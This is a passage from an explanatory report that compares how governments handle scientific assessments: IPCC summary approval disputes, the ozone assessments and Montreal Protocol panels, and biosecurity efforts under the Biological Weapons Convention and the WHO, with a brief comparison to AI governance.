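France proposed adding a figure from the longer report to the summary, showing the steps from emissions to warming. Fifteen governments supported it, and Saudi Arabia, India and China opposed it. As a compromise, India suggested a figure on historical and regional emissions, which would have drawn attention to the countries that industrialised early. A small-group discussion failed to reach agreement. When France tried again on the last day, Saudi Arabia replied that there had been no consensus, and the figure stayed out of the summary. Jim Skea, then a co-chair of the mitigation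 group, said many authors shared the disappointment.

The authors' draft survived both disputes. One government could not remove a sentence that nineteen others defended, and three governments kept out a figure that sixteen wanted. Adding something to the draft requires every government's consent, but a government that wants to remove something has to keep objecting until the others give in. India did not press its objection to the two-million-year sentence that far.

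On the Saturday evening, Denmark, Norway and Germany asked for a sentence saying that solar and wind electricity was now cheaper than energy from fossil fuels in many regions. Germany called it of "paramount" importance, and Saudi Arabia strongly opposed it. The authors proposed saying instead that keeping emission-intensive systems "may, in some regions and sectors, be more expensive" than moving to low-emission ones. India and Brazil thought even this favoured developed countries, but delegates approved it. The approved sentence did not mention solar, wind or fossil fuels, and it replaced a claim about current prices with one about what may be true.

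Governments on the other side of the climate argument also changed the text. France, Finland and Germany complained that the draft no longer mentioned the Paris Agreement, and the revised version did. China secured a clause saying that emissions growth slowed from 2.1 percent a year in the 2000s to 1.3 percent in the 2010s. The clause was accurate and came from the mitigation report. Most of the disputes at Interlaken were over which true statements to print, a question that the authors' expertise does not settle.

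The meeting ended on Sunday evening, two days late. Many delegates, including many from developing countries, could not change their travel plans and had left by Saturday night. One delegate who remained said, close to tears, that "the inclusive process is not happening".

### Which governments intervene

De Pryck writes that a small group of countries dominates these sessions. Hughes measured how small by counting the governments that the Earth Negotiations Bulletin mentions in its reports on the approval of the three working group summaries in 2021 and 2022. About 100 governments attend a typical session, but only 29, plus the EU, had more than 20 mentions. The shares were:

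| Government or group | Share of recorded interventions |
|---|---|
| EU and its member states | 24% |
| India | 15% |
| Saudi Arabia | 11% |
| United States | 9% |
| Saint Lucia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Trinidad and Tobago together | 6% |
| China | 3% |

Delegation size explains little of how much a country speaks. Japan has sent the largest delegations, averaging 15 people, but has spoken far less than India, which has averaged fewer than three. A high count of interventions does not mean obstruction, since the three Caribbean states often spoke in support of the authors. The counts also miss much of the bargaining, because the Bulletin does not name countries when it reports on contact groups and huddles. China's 3 percent may therefore understate its influence. At Interlaken, it was one of only three countries that kept out the French figure.

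Fourteen countries supplied 60 percent of the people who drafted the summaries in the last two IPCC assessments, and the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom supplied a third. Hughes therefore sees approval as the stage where developing countries can contest an account of climate change written mostly by Northern scientists. An objection from India or Brazil may both protect a negotiating position and correct a real bias, and observers can rarely separate the two using the record of the session.

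### Approved in October, not welcomed in December

In October 2018, governments meeting in South Korea approved the summary of a special report on 1.5°C of global warming. The UN climate conference that adopted the Paris Agreement had invited the IPCC to write the report. The summary concluded that holding warming to 1.5°C was still possible but would need "unprecedented" changes across society. The United States did not block the text, but then had a statement added to the minutes that its approval "should not be understood as U.S. endorsement" of all the findings.

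Two months later, the parties to the UN climate convention met in Katowice, Poland, for their yearly conference, COP24. Most wanted the conference to "welcome" the report, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it, the neutral term in UN usage. According to De Pryck, they feared that others would use the report to call for stronger action. The conference's final decision welcomed the report's "timely completion" without endorsing or rejecting its contents.

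All four governments belong to the IPCC, which had approved the summary by consensus. Donald Trump was president of the United States in both months, so a change of government does not explain the American position. Approving a summary commits a government only to the view that its sentences fairly reflect the research, while welcoming the same report in a negotiation about emission cuts helps other governments cite the report against it. Approval is therefore weak evidence that a government accepts the findings as a basis for policy, and refusal to welcome a report is weak evidence that it disputes the science.

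Supporters of the procedure generally expect that governments cannot question a statement in other international forums once they have approved it. Rajendra Pachauri, a former IPCC chair, told a UN summit in 2009 that governments had "full ownership" of the report because they had approved it. However, the American statement in the minutes shows that a government can approve a text and disown it at the same meeting.

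### The United States in 2025 and 2026

American officials had been among the most active participants in approval sessions, but they did not attend the IPCC's February 2025 meeting in Hangzhou, China. It was the first American absence in the panel's history, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). Delegates from 124 other countries agreed on the outlines of the next three working group reports, which allowed the nomination of authors to begin.

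On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave the IPCC. The order, reproduced in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), covers 66 bodies, including the UN climate convention. It directs federal agencies to take immediate steps to withdraw "as soon as possible". It states that membership, participation or support is contrary to American interests, but gives no reason specific to the IPCC and disputes none of its findings. It also lists the IPCC among non-UN organisations, although two UN agencies founded it, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme. Neither of those is on the withdrawal list.

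By the end of March, Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) was reporting significant pressure on the panel's budget because of the US withdrawal. The US Academic Alliance for the IPCC's *USAA-IPCC* describes a network of American universities that hold observer status and can therefore nominate authors without the government. The United States can keep its experts in the assessment, as it has in both AI assessments, but it has given up its say over the summary.

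Saudi Arabia has objected to IPCC texts since 1990 but has remained a member. It wants particular sentences changed and can only get that as a member. The chance to edit the summary gives governments that care about its wording a reason to stay, but it does little to keep a government that objects to belonging to the organisation.

### The timetable of the seventh assessment

The United States' withdrawal has not made it easier for the remaining governments to agree. Since January 2024 they have failed at six meetings in a row to decide when the three working group reports for the IPCC's seventh assessment report (AR7) should appear. *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025), from the climate news site Carbon Brief, described the impasse after the fourth of these failures, in Lima.

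One group of governments in the dispute wants all three reports ready for the next global stocktake, the Paris Agreement's regular review of progress in tackling climate change, which is due to finish in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation afterwards, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa.

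The case for a slower pace has some substance. The IPCC chose its authors only in August 2025, and *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) calls the compressed schedule of under three years unprecedented. Bomzan, writing for the Third World Network, a group of non-governmental observers, presents the governments that favour a slower pace as wanting a reasonable one that does not "politicise" climate science. Some governments also fear that a rush would shut out developing countries. But a climate envoy from a Pacific island state called it a "travesty" that a handful of countries keep delaying science that the envoy's people need to save lives.

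Bomzan lists the four options that were still on the table when the October session broke up:

| Option | Climate science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the climate science report would be finished by then. Options 1 and 4 would still get the other two reports to ministers before the stocktake ends, so the dispute is over whether approved findings on impacts and mitigation will be available when governments draw political conclusions.

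Skea, now the IPCC's chair, said in April that the reports could appear by the end of 2028 only if governments settled the timetable before the end of 2026. They met online in the first week of December and put the decision off again. The 2028 date is therefore probably out of reach, and the governments that wanted a later one have in effect got it without persuading the others. The reports' authors could not help settle the dispute, because there is no underlying chapter to check a date against.

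The dispute spread to the budget, as some countries opposed spending plans that they thought favoured one timetable. Without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend even the money it has. The December meeting agreed a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the resumed session. More than 30 African countries had warned beforehand that poor internet connections and power cuts would make an online meeting difficult. A negotiator from Chad said fewer than ten managed to take part.

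### Critics and defenders of approval

Chris Field and Vicente Barros, who helped to lead the IPCC, defend approval sessions for creating "broadly shared ownership" of the science. De Pryck calls approval one of the main reasons policymakers regard the IPCC as legitimate. She also finds that most government comments make the summary clearer, and that some give authors a useful "reality check" on abstract claims. The UN's biodiversity panel and the UN Environment Programme's *Global Environmental Outlook* have adopted similar procedures, but the founders of the UN's AI panel did not.

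Critics reply that governments come to own a blander text. Some researchers describe approved statements as lowest-common-denominator generalities. After the 2014 deletions, authors complained that the summary for policymakers had become a summary by policymakers. De Pryck observes that governments are unlikely to accept statements that could compromise their positions in the climate talks, and that approved language tends to avoid naming the actors or sectors responsible. The text is therefore likely to be weakest on the questions closest to a decision, which reduces its salience for the policymakers it is meant to serve.

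Governments can probably weaken a summary or shorten its list of findings, but they can hardly put false statements in it. At Interlaken, for example, when Iran asked for a mention of natural causes of warming, an author objected that their contribution was minimal. When India and Ecuador challenged a sentence marked "high confidence", the chair told them that such ratings were for the authors to decide. John Houghton, who long co-chaired the climate science group, wrote in 2007 that nobody had changed a summary for political or ideological reasons. The 2014 deletions make that hard to believe, because governments gave a political reason for them at the time.

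Reformers mostly want to work around government approval. Victor and colleagues, whose figures governments cut in 2014, suggested giving more prominence to the chapters and the technical summaries. The technical summaries are longer and more scientific than the approved summaries, and governments do not negotiate them line by line. Others want to move the most political questions to separate bodies outside government influence. Both ideas would produce sharper findings, but fewer governments would stand behind them. Campaign groups have begun to use the approved summaries as evidence in lawsuits over climate change.

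## The ozone assessments, written without government approval

Governments have relied on scientific assessments of the ozone layer since the 1980s without approving their text. Scientists write and review the reports, then send them to the parties to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls ozone-destroying chemicals. The parties decide whether to tighten the treaty. Nobody asks them to accept the findings, so a government that dislikes a report has no formal opportunity to reject it.

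The ozone work came before the IPCC and partly inspired it. Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator of the ozone treaty, recalls in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* recommending in the summer of 1987 that the United States propose a similar body for climate change. Some Reagan administration officials who usually opposed environmental rules liked the idea because they expected it to give governments more control over the science.

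### Rival reports, 1974 to 1981

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used as coolants in refrigerators, propellants in spray cans and solvents for cleaning electronics. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that CFCs could destroy ozone, the gas that shields life on Earth from harmful ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that they survive until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, then loses it to a free oxygen atom. The chlorine can then react with another ozone molecule, and the cycle can repeat many times.

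Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone, so the case for action rested on computer models. Governments and international bodies produced more than a dozen assessments in about ten years. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1976 that continued emissions would eventually destroy 2 to 20 percent of the ozone layer, most probably about 7 percent. It advised against regulating yet, but recommended starting within two years if a serious loss still looked possible. The New York Times reported that scientists backed new curbs on aerosols, while another newspaper reported in a headline that they opposed a ban.

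British scientists reached similar results. In 1979 a committee working for the Department of the Environment noted general agreement on an eventual ozone loss of 5 to 20 percent. But officials wrote the shorter policy section that came before the science, and concluded that strict regulation was "not warranted at present". Although the scientists of the two countries broadly agreed, each government could still point to its own report.

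Officials could also distort the science directly. In 1975 the manager of an American assessment of supersonic aircraft had its executive summary rewritten without telling the scientists, who had found that a large fleet would seriously threaten the ozone layer. The press took the new summary to mean that the scientists had found no such threat.

Robert Watson, a British chemist who ran NASA's research programme on the upper atmosphere, counted six or seven ozone assessments in about two years. In a 1995 interview later published by the climate research blog Klimazwiebel (2015), he said that industry looked at the differences between them and not at what they had in common. Involving more countries was not enough to solve this. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) ran an international committee on ozone from 1977, but its members had to write each report in one week-long meeting, and Watson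 complained that governments mostly sent officials instead of their best scientists.

### How one joint assessment replaced them

While planning NASA's next report, Watson invited Adrian Tuck of the UK Meteorological Office to contribute. Tuck declined, because a British government scientist could not easily join an American government assessment that might contradict British policy. Watson asked whether he would take part if the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) sponsored it, and Tuck said yes. NASA still funded the 1981 report, but three quarters of its authors came from outside the United States.

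That report estimated that up to about 15 percent of the ozone could disappear by the middle of the 21st century, according to Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues, who later chaired the assessments. Estimates then fell as modellers revised the chemistry. Watson recalled that industry grew complacent and stopped looking for substitutes, which he thought may have caused a decade of delay. An honest assessment of uncertain science can therefore delay action.

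The next assessment, *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, was much larger. Eighty scientists met in Germany in June 1984 to review what they knew and choose chapter leaders. More than 30 chapter meetings followed, and in July 1985 outside experts examined the drafts at a week-long workshop in Les Diablerets, Switzerland. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part, and the three volumes appeared in 1986. The sponsors were NASA, two other American agencies, the WMO, UNEP, the European Commission and the West German research ministry. Watson called the assessment "almost as free from politics as you can ever get an assessment". The sponsors could suggest names, but he said they had no control over who wrote or reviewed the report and could not censor it.

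Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), credits this report with decisive influence on policy. The process removed the rival studies in several steps. Modelling teams had used different reaction rates and emission figures, so outsiders could not tell whether they disagreed about chemistry or only about inputs. Watson and others published agreed reaction rates, and the teams then ran the same scenarios. The results still varied by latitude and season, but every model showed a loss. If emissions of the two main CFCs continued at the 1980 rate, ozone at an altitude of 40 kilometres would fall by about 40 percent or more.

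Nearly all the leading researchers took part in the assessment, so few were left who could write a credible counter-report. European governments also could not easily dismiss it as American, since the European Commission and a German ministry had sponsored it.

The writers also avoided recommending any policy, which left opponents less to attack. Watson kept his views on regulation private until a US senator asked for them at a hearing around 1985. He then suggested a worldwide freeze on CFCs and a cut of about 20 percent. He thought Rowland, who had long called for controls, could never chair an international assessment, because opponents would say he had fitted the findings to his opinions.

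### The European Community and Japan before 1987

After the joint assessment, governments could no longer cite a national study, but the assessment did not make them want controls. When formal negotiations opened in December 1986, the twelve-member European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union still opposed controls. Benedick says they argued that alternatives to CFCs did not exist, cost too much or would not work. The dispute had largely moved from atmospheric chemistry to cost, which the assessment did not cover, though Benedick also says that some governments kept using scientific uncertainty as an excuse for delay.

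The Community's position rested largely on data from a few manufacturers, including Britain's ICI, France's Atochem and Germany's Hoechst. Benedick's delegation once came across an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. In 1985 the British government stopped funding the Antarctic research mission that had just discovered the "ozone hole", a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. American chemical companies paid for the mission to continue because they wanted the uncertainty resolved.

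Scholars disagree about how much the science contributed to the opponents' decision to sign in September 1987. The political scientist Peter Haas stresses the role of an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share an understanding of a problem and carry it into government. Karen Litfin found this to be only a partial explanation, according to *Science backs the politically correct*, a review of her work on the India Environment Portal. In *Ozone discourses*, Litfin (1994) gives more weight to "knowledge brokers", people who interpret research for policymakers and choose how to frame it.

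Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, emphasise commercial interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and DuPont, the world's largest producer, could expect international controls to create a better market for newer chemicals. They count the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation as further causes. An alliance of about 500 American producers and users accepted international controls in September 1986. This was after the joint assessment, but also while companies feared that the United States might regulate them unilaterally, so the timing is consistent with either explanation.

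American pressure mattered too. A timeline in the University of Oregon's *CFCs and Other Ozone Depleting Substances* shows that Congress threatened unilateral cuts and trade bans before the Montreal meeting. However, the United States almost changed its position. Late in the talks, opponents of controls within the administration suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Congress, scientists and the press ridiculed the idea, and President Reagan personally confirmed the strong American position.

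Negotiators settled the size of the CFC cut by bargaining. In an oral history from ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections, Benedick's deputy describes him arguing in a back room over the percentage and the target year, which were left blank in the treaty article. No scientific report had specified either number. The parties agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and 24 countries, including Japan, signed along with the European Community on 16 September 1987.

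The ozone hole probably influenced the negotiators as well, although nobody had yet proved what caused it. Watson thought it mattered a great deal to the Europeans, but he urged negotiators not to base the treaty on it because he feared the effort would backfire if the hole turned out to be natural. On this evidence, the joint assessment made agreement possible by giving negotiators a common account of the danger, but American pressure and commercial interest better explain why the cut was as deep as 50 percent.

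### The Ozone Trends Panel and DuPont's reversal

Watson also led the Ozone Trends Panel, which NASA, the WMO and other agencies set up in 1986 to find out whether ozone was already declining outside Antarctica. Most assessments only review published research, but this panel reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite measurements. Earlier analysts had averaged readings over the whole world and year, which hid losses that varied with latitude and season. Rowland and his student Neil Harris examined the stations' readings month by month and found a decline. Watson had put Rowland in charge of this part of the work, though he would not have let him chair the panel.

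The panel released its summary on 15 March 1988. Ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent between 1969 and 1986, including over some of the most populated parts of the world, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*, a chronology of the issue. The panel attributed the decline to human emissions.

Eleven days earlier, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, had refused a request from three US senators to stop making CFCs. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper, reproduces part of his letter, which repeated a 1975 promise to stop production if the chemicals threatened health but denied that the evidence called for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". After the panel reported, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. A reader's letter in the Los Angeles Times, *Depletion of Ozone Layer*, refers to the newspaper's 25 March report of the decision.

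This is the clearest case of an ozone assessment changing an important actor's position. DuPont changed its position within days, and its chairman's letter shows what the company had said just before. But DuPont had other reasons to change. It dominated a CFC market worth $2.7 billion a year and was ahead in developing substitutes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. One of its scientists, Mack McFarland, had served on the panel, although the members had promised secrecy and there is no evidence that he told the company the findings early. The assessment probably determined when DuPont changed its position, and the prospect of selling substitutes made the change affordable.

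When UNEP and the WMO reported in 1991 that ozone was disappearing faster than expected, DuPont responded by bringing forward its own deadline for ending CFC production to 1996 (Los Angeles Times, *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out*, 1991).

### The treaty's standing panels

Article 6 of the Montreal Protocol requires the parties to reassess their controls at least every four years, starting in 1990, and to convene panels of experts at least a year beforehand. The panels report through the treaty's secretariat. Watson had already lined up authors and chapters for NASA's next report, and he recalled that UNEP's head, Mostafa Tolba, adopted them without changes. The first panels covered atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Final Report*, their chairs presented the findings to a working group of governments in 1989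 and answered questions. Watson also showed the delegates how different cuts would change the amount of chlorine in the atmosphere.

| Assessment | Published | What governments decided next |
|---|---|---|
| *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* | 1986 | Montreal, 1987: halve CFC use by the end of the century |
| First treaty panels | 1989 | London, 1990: end CFC use by 2000 |
| Second round | 1991 | Copenhagen, 1992: developed countries end CFC use by 1996 |
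| Third round | 1994 | Vienna, 1995: set a date for ending methyl bromide, a pesticide, in developed countries |

This sequence does not prove that the reports caused the decisions. Falkner (2005) argues that businesses, both those that made CFCs and those that used them, played a key role in the treaty's tightening between 1988 and 1995. But because the reports followed a regular timetable, governments always had a recent one when they reviewed the treaty.

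Governments can still influence the assessments through appointments. Watson remained listed as a co-chair of the 2006 scientific assessment although he said he had done almost nothing on it. His colleagues had asked him to stay because they feared that the George W. Bush administration would fill a vacancy with someone unsuitable.

### The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel

The parties merged the technology and economics panels in 1990 to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). It advises them on where industry can replace a chemical, how soon and at what cost.

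The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* sets the panel's size at about 18 to 22 members. Governments nominate members, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. About half should come from developing countries. Members may not currently represent a government or take instructions from one. Technical committees of about 20 people each do most of the detailed work. The panel must report by consensus, with minority views recorded, and may not recommend policy. Members declare their financial interests every year and may have to withdraw from a subject where they have a conflict of interest, though a strong opinion doesn't count as one.

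Many of the experts work for the companies that the treaty regulates. Parson describes the arrangement in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, a 2002 article in Issues in Science and Technology. The organisers created separate groups for refrigerants, solvents, foams and aerosols, and filled them mainly with engineers from firms that used CFCs. They excluded CFC producers at first, because negotiators distrusted them, and admitted them in 1990. Each group judged which alternatives would work for particular uses, one use at a time. A solvent supplier might exaggerate the merits of its own product, but competitors and customers in the same room knew enough to challenge it.

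Companies sent good engineers because they needed help making the 50 percent cut that the treaty had already ordered. The groups were protected from antitrust law and could solve problems that even the largest firms could not solve alone. Participants also learned which markets were about to open. Parson found that the method failed when participants thought they could block further controls, because they then made little serious effort. It also failed when a finding might make or ruin a particular firm, because people stopped sharing information.

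The panel repeatedly found that industry could cut ozone-depleting substances faster than governments had assumed, and its estimates usually proved accurate or slightly cautious. Governments did not always follow its estimates, but they seldom disputed them. Critics called the panel too timid about as often as too bold.

Governments could use these findings without signing them because they kept control of every decision. They had chosen the questions and appointed the panel, and they could set a slower timetable without disputing its advice. Industry could hardly call a cut impossible when its own engineers had described how to make it. Governments in the IPCC endorse a text and then argue about what it commits them to, whereas a government under the Montreal Protocol in effect endorses a finding when it votes to tighten the controls.

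Parson thought the IPCC's assessments of ways to cut emissions compared poorly with the ozone assessments. He blamed broad chapters, few industry experts and a summary that governments negotiate. He favoured the ozone model but did not claim that it would work everywhere.

### China, India and the Multilateral Fund

China and India did not sign in 1987. An Indian diplomat had told Benedick early in the negotiations that ozone was a "rich man's problem – rich man's solution". Industrialised countries had released most of the CFCs, while poorer countries were only starting to buy refrigerators in large numbers. The treaty gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and restricted trade with countries that stayed out, but it did not guarantee money for new equipment.

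At their London meeting in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay developing countries' extra costs of replacing the chemicals. They planned $160 million for the first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992.

The diplomat's complaint was about who should pay. Money and the prospect of losing trade resolved it, which further research could not have done. The assessments still help sustain the bargain, because the parties ask TEAP to study how much the Fund needs before donors negotiate their contributions. IISD, which publishes the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, describes such a request for 2024 to 2026.

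The treaty now has 198 parties, including the European Union. Universal membership alone does not show how much the treaty changed, because the early signatories may have begun cutting CFCs before it bound them. Economists have tested this possibility.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, so few firms had to change. A few companies also build the most capable AI models, but they can lose control of the supply. A refrigerator factory needs new coolant every year and stops when its supplier does. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), anyone with suitable computers can copy and run the model, even if the developer later withdraws it.

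Substitutes made it much easier for opponents of ozone regulation to give way. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on alternatives had helped policy along well before 1987. Some alternatives came from unexpected sources. AT&T and a small Florida company, for example, developed a solvent from citrus fruit that could replace a CFC in cleaning circuit boards. Customers wanted cold food and clean electronics and did not care which chemical provided them. Users of AI, however, want the capability itself, and the same skill that finds software flaws for engineers to repair also helps attackers. A safer model may be a partial substitute, but a company cannot simply replace a dangerous capability with a harmless one that does the same job.

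Ozone loss is also a single quantity that instruments can measure. Even so, 14 years passed between the 1974 hypothesis and the Trends Panel's findings, and the models had not predicted the Antarctic hole. American and Japanese satellites did not flag it because their software rejected such low readings as errors. Researchers can count AI incidents and test models for particular abilities, but AI risk has no agreed measure that would settle an argument between governments about loss of control.

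Parson's conditions for a successful technology panel are also hard to meet. Companies joined the ozone groups because binding cuts already applied to them and because the groups' answers rarely decided which firm would win. Parson advised against using the method for technologies that confer a decisive competitive advantage. AI developers compete over the knowledge such a panel would need, which limits how far anyone could copy the ozone design for AI.

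CFCs and halons, a related group of chemicals, had military uses, including in firefighting, but armies could adopt replacements without falling behind their rivals. Governments expect AI to affect the balance of military power, so they have a much stronger reason to withhold information than they did in the ozone talks.

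## Biosecurity, where states refuse the scientific body or the data

Ozone scientists had a standing panel to write for and could measure the atmosphere without any government's permission. In biosecurity, the effort to prevent the misuse or accidental release of dangerous pathogens, governments have withheld either the panel or the data. The members of the treaty that bans biological weapons have never agreed to set up a scientific panel. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a panel on the origins of new diseases, but it could not settle how COVID-19 began, partly because China did not supply records it had requested. A government that refuses the panel or the data does not have to dispute a finding, because none has been made.

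### The protocol that the United States rejected in 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 has no system for checking that its members comply. In 1995 they began negotiating a protocol that would add one to the treaty. Governments would have declared certain laboratories and factories, and a new international organisation would have visited some of them. By the spring of 2001 the chairman of the talks, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise.

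More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments in the talks had backed the draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention as the basis for a decision. On 25 July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said in Geneva that the United States could not support it, even with changes. The negotiations then broke down (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*).

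Mahley's main objection in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) was that the checks would not catch violators. Inspectors can monitor chemical weapons because the factories that make the key ingredients are few and easy to recognise. But almost any biological facility of some size could switch to weapons work, and Mahley put the number of relevant American sites in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands. Governments would therefore have declared an almost random selection of sites, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of those, mostly in countries unlikely to be making weapons. American officials also concluded that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not produce reliable information.

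He also objected to what inspectors would learn. The United States had the most extensive biodefence programme of any country in the talks, and declarations covering all of that work would have exposed sensitive parts of it. Company secrets were also at risk, because a visitor could estimate a firm's market from the capacity of its plant. A firm that used its right to conceal equipment might look guilty.

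Mahley's objections that the protocol was too weak to find anything and too intrusive to accept are consistent if inspection of any strength does more harm than its findings justify. Whether it does is partly a technical question, and the Convention had no scientific panel to examine it. Other governments thought the same text would help. At a House hearing that month, where Mahley gave the testimony published as *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the former ambassador James Leonard conceded that the draft was imperfect but argued that completing it would make the United States safer. A panel could have advised both men on what inspectors were likely to detect, but not on how much secrecy a government should give up for it.

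The negotiators also disagreed about trade. Some delegations wanted countries that joined the protocol to dissolve their export-control groups, which Mahley called "flatly unacceptable". Defenders of the American decision argue that the talks would have failed over such demands anyway. They may be right, but the American speech ended the talks, so their claim can't be tested.

### The American laws that followed the anthrax letters

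Less than two months after Mahley's speech, someone began mailing anthrax to American news organisations and senators. The letters killed five people and made 17 others ill. The USA PATRIOT Act, which President George W. Bush signed in October 2001, made it a crime to possess biological agents without a peaceful justification. It also barred certain people, including those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing the most dangerous ones.

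The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 required every laboratory that held a listed pathogen to register with the government. A 1996 law had required this only of laboratories that sent or received such material. The 2002 act also required staff with access to the pathogens to pass a security check.

| | Draft protocol | American laws of 2001 and 2002 |
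|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Governments, to an international organisation | Laboratories, to American agencies |
| Who inspects | International staff | American officials |
| Main target | States with secret weapons programmes | People and laboratories in the United States |
| What other governments learn | Which sites a state declares and what visitors see there | Nothing directly |

The attack explains these laws much better than the refusal does. The first law came about five weeks after the first letters, and both laws dealt with the danger the letters had exposed, that an individual could misuse a pathogen. The FBI later concluded that the sender was a scientist at an American army laboratory. Britain, which had supported the protocol, passed its own pathogen security law in December 2001. Governments on both sides of the protocol dispute therefore responded similarly to the letters.

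The refusal had more influence on what the United States asked of other countries. Mahley told reporters on the day of his speech that the Convention already obliged its members to punish offenders at home, and in November Bush urged them to pass strict criminal laws. His administration had thus preferred domestic law to international inspection before the anthrax letters arrived, but the new laws passed only because of the letters. Domestic laws also could not replace the protocol, because they gave other governments no way to check on American biodefence work.

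### The talks on scientific advice since 2022

Members of the Convention took 21 years to return to verification. In December 2022 they set up a Working Group on strengthening the treaty and included scientific advice among its tasks. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) reproduces their decision to "develop with a view to establishing" a mechanism to review science and technology and advise them. This wording committed them to designing the mechanism but left its creation for later.

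Richard Guthrie, who reports on the meetings for CBW Events, wrote in *The closure of the Sixth Session and some reflections* (2025) that the chair had based his proposal on the Scientific Advisory Board of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Delegates have since settled much of the design. Experts would act as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. The mechanism would report to members every year and could set up temporary groups on particular subjects.

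By August 2026, delegates had not decided what should happen to an expert who hides a conflict of interest, or whether the government that nominated the expert should share the blame. They also disagreed about when the new bodies would need consensus. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, set that dispute aside so that other work could continue.

Most delegations broadly support the draft. Only Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). In February 2026, Russia called the discussion a "first reading" of the text, though the group was in its fourth year. Meyer firmly rejected that description, according to Guthrie's *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026). A week before the August session, Iranian and Russian ministers agreed to cooperate more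 closely in several forums, including the Convention.

In August the United States raised its own objections to the draft text on the proposed scientific body. It was the only delegation to stay outside a compromise on regional and gender balance in the selection of experts. It also opposed letting donors other than member states, such as the EU, pay into a fund for cooperation, for reasons Guthrie found unclear. It wanted to delete a sentence about the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for biologists developed in part by a Chinese university. China replied that earlier drafts had said "endorse" and that it would not accept anything weaker than "acknowledge", while Iran suggested "take note".

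These objections have more force than the American vote against the UN's AI panel had, because the Working Group decides by consensus and any one member can prevent the Convention from getting its scientific mechanism. In the General Assembly, other states outvoted the United States, and the panel started work.

A member can also block the scientific mechanism over something unrelated to science. Many developing countries want a second mechanism to promote peaceful cooperation in biology, and delegates have arranged the two texts to mirror each other. The cooperation text revives an old dispute over export controls, where importing countries want to challenge refusals to sell to them and exporting countries want to keep the decision to themselves. Guthrie thinks sanctions and trade restrictions are probably the hardest issue left, and the scientific mechanism can't go ahead until that issue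 is settled.

By late August delegates had agreed on 93.5 percent of the draft, either formally or in informal talks, but each paragraph remains provisional until they accept the whole. Meyer opened the August session by citing recent reports of AI designing viruses unknown in nature, and warned that governments might not keep up with such advances. The group's last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026, and its report goes to a conference of all members in 2027. The Convention therefore still has no scientific panel as of the start of December.

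Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that he was optimistic but that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Meyer wanted the 2027 conference to be able to put some decisions into effect immediately, because the following one is not until 2032. Some individual delegates have begun to suggest quietly that biological weapons control should move to a different forum. Guthrie thinks the obvious choice is the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons and could cover scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks.

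### COVID-19 and the records that China did not supply

The WHO was able to create its panel without consensus on every detail. In May 2020 its members asked for an investigation into the source of the COVID-19 virus, and in November 2021 its Director-General set up the Scientific Advisory Group for the Origins of Novel Pathogens (SAGO). The 27 experts served in a personal capacity and met 52 times. They published *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (WHO, 2025) on 27 June 2025.

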